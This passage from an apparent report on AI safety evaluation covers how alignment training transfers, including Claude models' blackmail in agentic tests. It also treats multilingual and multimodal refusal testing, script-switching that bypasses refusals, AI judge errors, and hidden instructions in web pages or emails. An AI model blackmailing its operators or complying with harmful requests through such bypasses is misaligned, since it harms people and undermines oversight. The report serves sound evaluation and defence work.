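| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1 |

The advice data was the least like the tests. In it, a person asks for help with an ethical problem and the model answers without using tools or taking any action itself. But training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit, where training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour.

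A forecast based on how closely the training data resembles the test would have ranked these datasets in the wrong order. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct actions. They also found that answer quality mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

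Once a developer has trained a model on something close to a test, a good score on that test does little to predict how the model will behave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those used to test it, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In the original failure, Claude 4's training to avoid harm did not fully transfer to situations where the model could act through tools. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

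A model's answers to open questions about its values are easy to test and looked like a promising predictor of blackmail. Among models that the researchers had trained on documents about the constitution, those that gave better answers also blackmailed less. However, the amount of training text varied between these models, and more text may have improved both scores. The correlation might not hold for a model trained in some other way.

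Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which most of the first attempts did not transfer and the researchers found the successful one by trying many variants. Kutasov and colleagues say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict their methods' effects in new settings.

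A forecast of behaviour also has to allow for later training. The improvements in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at avoiding harm. In a 2026 report on AI agents that repair alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive training on other tasks. For now, developers mostly measure behaviour once they have a model to test. All the methods listed in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), including fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, work this way.

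### Forecasting side effects from the fine-tuning data

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data would like to know beforehand whether this will weaken the model's refusals or cause other misbehaviour. In 2026 studies of side effects, Li and colleagues found that misalignment weakened as questions became less like the training data, and Askin and colleagues found that it spread further when the model had learned the task well. These findings suggest where to look for damage, but they don't show how much to expect.

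Training data alone can't predict transfer, because training on the same harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests in one of Hawkins and colleagues' small models and lowered it in another. A forecast would also need to include something about the model, perhaps how similar its vectors for the new examples are to its vectors for harmful requests.

It would also need to capture more than the topic of the data or whether the examples show good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues used similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well, yet the rate of misbehaviour after training was 15% with one set of answers and 3% with another. The model's internal features might reflect such differences better, but they have given false alarms, as with the web documents that Vetter and colleagues tested.

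A fair test would hold back some results until the forecasts are complete, as Longpre and colleagues did for loss. Hawkins and colleagues' 357 fine-tuned models would be a good place to start. Researchers could fit a formula to some of the models and languages, then check whether it predicts where safety declined in the rest.

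## How should evaluations cover untrained pairings?

Forecasts of refusals are not yet good enough to rely on, so developers have to find most gaps by testing. Suppose a developer wants to check an assistant in 10 languages, for 18 kinds of harm, in three media (text, images and speech) and in four settings (ordinary chat, questions about an uploaded document, writing code, and acting as an agent with software tools). That makes 10 × 18 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 combinations, or cells. With 20 requests per cell and five tries at each, the developer would have to grade 216,000 answers for each new version of the model.

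### Covering every pair

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. One of their methods, pairwise coverage, is to choose tests so that any two values of different factors occur together at least once. One test might combine Swahili with weapons, another Swahili with speech, and a third weapons with speech. The developer above needs at least 180 tests, because there are 10 × 18 = 180 pairs of a language and a kind of harm, and each test can include only one such pair.

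Here, 180 tests are also enough. The languages are numbered from 0 to 9 and the harms from 0 to 17, and each language-harm pair gets one test. The sum of the pair's two numbers determines the rest of the test: its remainder after division by 3 gives the medium, and its remainder after division by 4 gives the setting. For example, language 7 and harm 12 add up to 19, which gives medium 1 and setting 3. Every language and every harm is then tested in every medium and every setting, and every medium is tested in every setting.

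| What the tests must include | Fewest tests | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every language, harm, medium and setting once | 18 | 0.8% |
| Every pair | 180 | 8.3% |
| Every group of three | 720 | 33.3% |
| Every combination | 2,160 | 100% |

Pairwise tests work well when a failure depends on one or two factors. If refusals are weak throughout Swahili, 18 of the 180 tests could reveal it. But suppose the model fails only when a request is spoken, in Swahili and about weapons. Only one test combines Swahili with weapons, and there is a one-in-three chance that it uses speech.

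It is unclear how often language models have three-way failures like this. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing combinations of at least language, cultural context, and the user's fluency or expertise, which would require more than pairwise coverage. Unlike in ordinary software, a faulty combination in a model may go wrong in only 3% of answers, so each of the 180 tests has to include many requests.

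### Estimating the untested cells

Results from tested pairings can help estimate results for untested ones. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in written English, 6% in written Swahili and 4% in spoken English. Switching from English to Swahili multiplies the odds of compliance by about 3.1, and switching from writing to speech multiplies them by about 2.0. If the two effects are independent, the estimated compliance rate for spoken Swahili is 11.5%. If a test instead found 30%, that would mean language and medium interact, and similar estimates for other languages would be suspect.

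Item response theory does this for individual questions. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate a model's robustness from the difficulty of requests and languages. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) introduces a version called Multilingual-IRT. Like Zhang and colleagues' equation, it allows for questions that are unusually hard, and models that are unusually weak, in a particular language. It also separates the effects of a question's content and its language on how well the question distinguishes between models.

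The method was fitted to answers from 25 models on a set of exam questions in 29 languages. It predicted missing answers with 11% to 16% lower binary cross-entropy than the best method based on accuracy alone. Like a language model's loss, binary cross-entropy is lower when the forecast gave a higher probability to what actually happened. If the older method had scored 0.50, it would typically have given the actual result a probability of about 61%, and the new one would have given it 64% to 66%, which is a useful but modest gain. The fitted model also flagged possible translation errors in all 28 non-English languages, while simpler methods found them mostly in a few.

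In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the assumption behind such methods, though not Multilingual-IRT itself. They fitted ordinary versions of the theory separately in each language, using about 100 open models, school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in seven. They then compared how the questions ranked in different languages, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (identical order). For the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.54 when questions were ranked by difficulty but only 0.19 when they were ranked by how well they separated strong models from weak ones.

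Translating a question often changed its difficulty. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier in translation than in English. For those questions, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average. In Swahili, 63% of the mathematics questions and 69% of the knowledge questions shifted.

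These findings support the extra terms in Multilingual-IRT, which are meant to capture such shifts. They also mean a developer can't skip a language altogether, because estimating the shifts requires some answers in that language. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and asked no safety questions, so the size of the problem for refusals is unknown.

Two papers have used item response theory to reduce the number of questions in safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) fitted it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to recover a model's full score when each question was chosen based on the model's earlier answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues) cut costs by at least 80% on benchmarks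 where a shorter test could closely reproduce the full test's ranking of models.

A short test that reproduces a score or a ranking may still be bad at finding gaps. A request that 191 of 192 models refuse does little to rank them, but a safety tester most wants to find the one model that answers it. Short tests are therefore better for comparing models, or noticing that one has changed, than for deciding that an untested pairing is safe.

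*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* reports that many questions in benchmarks for models that accept images can be answered from the text or the image alone. A test labelled "image and text" may therefore not measure the ability to combine the two, so the paper estimates image-only, text-only and combined ability separately.

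### Which cells to test first

A developer can rank cells by

priority = severity × reach × P(compliance rate > limit),

where severity is how bad a harmful answer would be, reach is how many people might get one, and the last term is the probability that the model complies more often than the developer will accept.

The probability that a cell's true rate exceeds the limit depends on how uncertain the forecast is and on how much both the ability and the refusals are expected to transfer. Suppose the limit is 15% and the forecast for two cells is 10%. If the first forecast has a standard error of one percentage point, there is almost no chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. If the second has a standard error of five points, the chance is about 16%, so the second cell should be tested first. Once a cell has clearly failed, repairing it is more important than testing it further.

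The number of users a language has matters most for harm that people come across by accident, such as bad medical advice. It is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can write in any language that a translation program supports. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in ordinary tests. For ordinary tests, it suggests three tiers, with full tests in high-priority languages, basic tests in others, and a minimum safety standard for languages with little data.

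France's national institute for AI evaluation suggests starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change that decision. It also advises beginning with light tests and going deeper only where they show a signal, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Drawing some cells by lot

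Developers should choose some of the pairings they test at random. If they test only the pairings they consider risky, they will miss failures in the ones they wrongly judged safe, and they won't be able to estimate how common failures are overall.

Suppose the developer tests the 160 cells with the highest priority and 100 drawn at random from the other 2,000. The model exceeds the limit in 24 of the first group and 3 of the second. Each randomly drawn cell represents 20 cells, so the estimate for the whole grid is 24 + 3 × 20 = 84 failing cells, or 3.9%. Pooling the results would give 27 out of 260, or 10.4%, which is far too high because the sample overrepresents risky cells.

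The estimate is still rough. If three of 100 random cells fail, the number of failures among the other 2,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 170. Even if 60 cells drawn at random from the whole grid showed no failures, about 100 of the 2,160 could still fail. But random sampling at least lets the developer calculate these limits, which is impossible when someone chooses the cells by judgement.

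Drawing new cells for each version also makes it harder to train a model for the test. A developer who always tests the same 180 cells could get misleadingly good results, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on familiar dilemmas.

### Translated or written from scratch?

Testers can use translated prompts to ask the same thing in every language, but only if the translations are good. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked 500 prompts that a language model had translated into Bengali and 500 it had translated into Malay. They found errors in 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones. After another round of automatic checking and correction, followed by human review, the error rates were 12% and 3%.

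An accurately translated benchmark can still test for the wrong harms. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated benchmarks inherit the kinds of harm in their English source. Its own test adds 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on local laws, institutions and online platforms. Some requests are also harmful in one country but not in another. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a request meant to test whether models would help to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team had set its Cantonese test in Canada, where that copyright expired in 2016, so helping with the request would not have been a violation.

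*LinguaSafe* has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, made up of translated prompts, prompts adapted to the local culture and text originally written in each language. Its vulnerability score (higher is worse) combines how often a model gives unsafe answers with how well it recognises harmful text in multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, though the benchmark places both languages in its middle group for available data. Taking one language from each group would therefore be a poor way to choose which languages to test.

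However, Ning and colleagues did not use the same prompts in every language, so some of the gap between Thai and Hungarian may come from the prompts. Claude was also unusually likely to treat harmless Thai prompts as harmful. Their main results don't separate native from translated prompts, so they can't show how much this difference matters. A developer needs translated prompts to compare languages and native prompts to find harms that an English writer would not think of.

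### Mixed languages and other scripts

People often mix languages in one sentence or write a language in another script, for example by typing Hindi in Latin letters. *Minionese*, by Ifebi and colleagues, covers four forms of text in 18 languages: ordinary translation, mixed languages, a different script, and repeated machine translation. It has 55,440 prompts, half of them harmless, and the researchers used it to test three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

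The effect of script depended heavily on the language. Aya Expanse complied with 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean and 98% in Korean written in a different script. Qwen2.5's compliance in Yoruba fell from 75% to zero when the script changed. Averaging over languages or over scripts would hide both results. A pairwise test set that included script as a factor would cover them, since each involves only a language and a script. Compliance with mixed-language prompts varied less across languages, and was moderate to high even in some languages where another script had produced none.

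The very high figures need some caution because Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent answer that was not a refusal as compliance. Their coherence check covered only the answer's language, length and characters, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would pass. The results are good evidence that refusals disappear, but weaker evidence that the models gave useful help.

Treating the four forms of text as separate media would double the grid from 2,160 cells to 4,320. Pairwise coverage would still need at least 180 tests, because languages and harms would remain the two largest factors.

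### Failures that show up only sometimes

Because the same request can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time, testers also have to decide how often to repeat it. If the probability of a harmful answer is p on each try, the chance of seeing at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single try has a 2% chance of revealing the problem, ten tries have an 18% chance and 50 tries have a 64% chance. Repeated tries matter most in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more. Varied requests are still needed, because five tries at one request usually reveal less than one try at each of five requests.

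Testers also have to distinguish refusals from confusion. When Vij and colleagues tested a Telugu request about a Japanese man's family, one answer drifted between Telugu and English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The answer was neither a refusal nor dangerous help, and their annotators added a "not applicable" label for such cases. Testers can check for confusion more systematically by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that is equally hard to understand. If the model cannot answer the harmless version, the tester should record the result as "not understood" instead of "safe", and test again when the model gets better at the language.

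### AI judges make different mistakes in different languages

Large tests rely on language models to grade the answers. Vij and colleagues compared one such model's grades with those of human annotators in ten languages. The table shows the six languages in which the model and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers.

| Language | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
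| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |

Most often, the model had given a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. Errors like this make a model look safer than it is, and they can create false differences between languages. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and the true rate of harmful answers is p, then

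observed rate = s · p + f · (1 − p), and so p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

Suppose 20% of answers are harmful in both English and Japanese, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in both. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English but only 60% in Japanese, it will report harm rates of 23% for English and 16% for Japanese, and the model will seem safer in Japanese. With a sample of human labels in each language, testers can estimate how often the judge catches harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones, then correct the reported rates. The human labels can also be wrong. Most languages in the exercise had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when shown the same prompt again.

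### What institutes and developers test

The comparison of judges was part of a Singapore-led exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. It is probably the best-documented attempt at shared multilingual safety testing. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages and five categories of harm, using only text. Even this small grid, with at most 50 combinations of language and harm category, required more than 6,000 new translations, although some languages had only part of the prompts.

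On average, annotators found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Some prompts were harmless, so the remaining 15% and 26% are not rates of compliance with harmful requests. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, within about 10% to 15%. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of the answers acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. The main results come from a single run, although Vij and colleagues found that repeated runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent.

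According to UK AISI, the institutes' network has since run a third joint exercise, on AI agents. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI lists the guidance's topics as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full ability, and running and recording tests. The list does not include how to choose languages and media.

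Developers have reported little safety work across languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* reviewed 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty of them supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. That count dates from 2025, and Anthropic has since reported refusal tests in seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview.

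Public benchmarks mostly cover 10 to 20 languages, and few combine languages with media such as images. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese and includes requests that combine text and images. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. Adding a language requires people who know both the language and the weapons science, and export controls may restrict who can see the prompts. English tests may understate what a model can do in these fields, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages.

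How developers report their results also matters, because an average can obscure a low score in one language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* recalculated older scores for harmlessness in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

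The paper recommends reporting the worst language alongside the average, which is sensible with large samples. With small ones, the worst result is partly bad luck. If a model's true compliance rate were 5% in each of 180 cells, and each cell were tested with 20 requests, the worst cell would almost certainly show a rate of 20% or more. Testers should retest the worst cells with new requests before drawing conclusions about them.

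### When to test again

Fine-tuning is the clearest reason to repeat a test, since fine-tuning on even harmless examples has changed refusals in languages that were not in the training data. But a small repeat test may miss such a change. A tester needs about 590 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 2% to 5%. With 100 answers per cell, the tester would have to pool several cells, such as all those in one language, and check individual cells only if the pooled rate has changed.

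Adding an eleventh language creates 216 new cells, and adding a fourth medium creates 720. Either addition requires at least 18 more tests to keep every pair covered. The developer should also repeat some of the old tests, because the new training may have changed their results.

Companies that build on a commercial model may not know when it changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that item response theory can detect when a provider has replaced the model behind a service. A company could regularly run a short set of questions and repeat the larger test when the pattern of answers shifts. It should also test again when the provider changes a filter, even if the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which one failed.

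Tests go out of date. Once an English benchmark has leaked into training data, its translations are compromised too, because a model that learned the English answers may recognise the same questions in Korean. The Frontier Model Forum calls for keeping test sets private and replacing them on a schedule, but does not say how often.

Deployment can also reveal uses the developer did not plan for. If users start playing Yoruba voice messages to an assistant tested mainly on written English, the developer could begin with a few dozen spoken Yoruba requests covering the most severe harms, and expand the test if any get past its safeguards. Access to email or the web adds another risk, because a message or page in any language can contain hidden instructions that a filter built mainly for English may miss. Tests would then need to cover the languages the assistant might read as well as those its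 users write.
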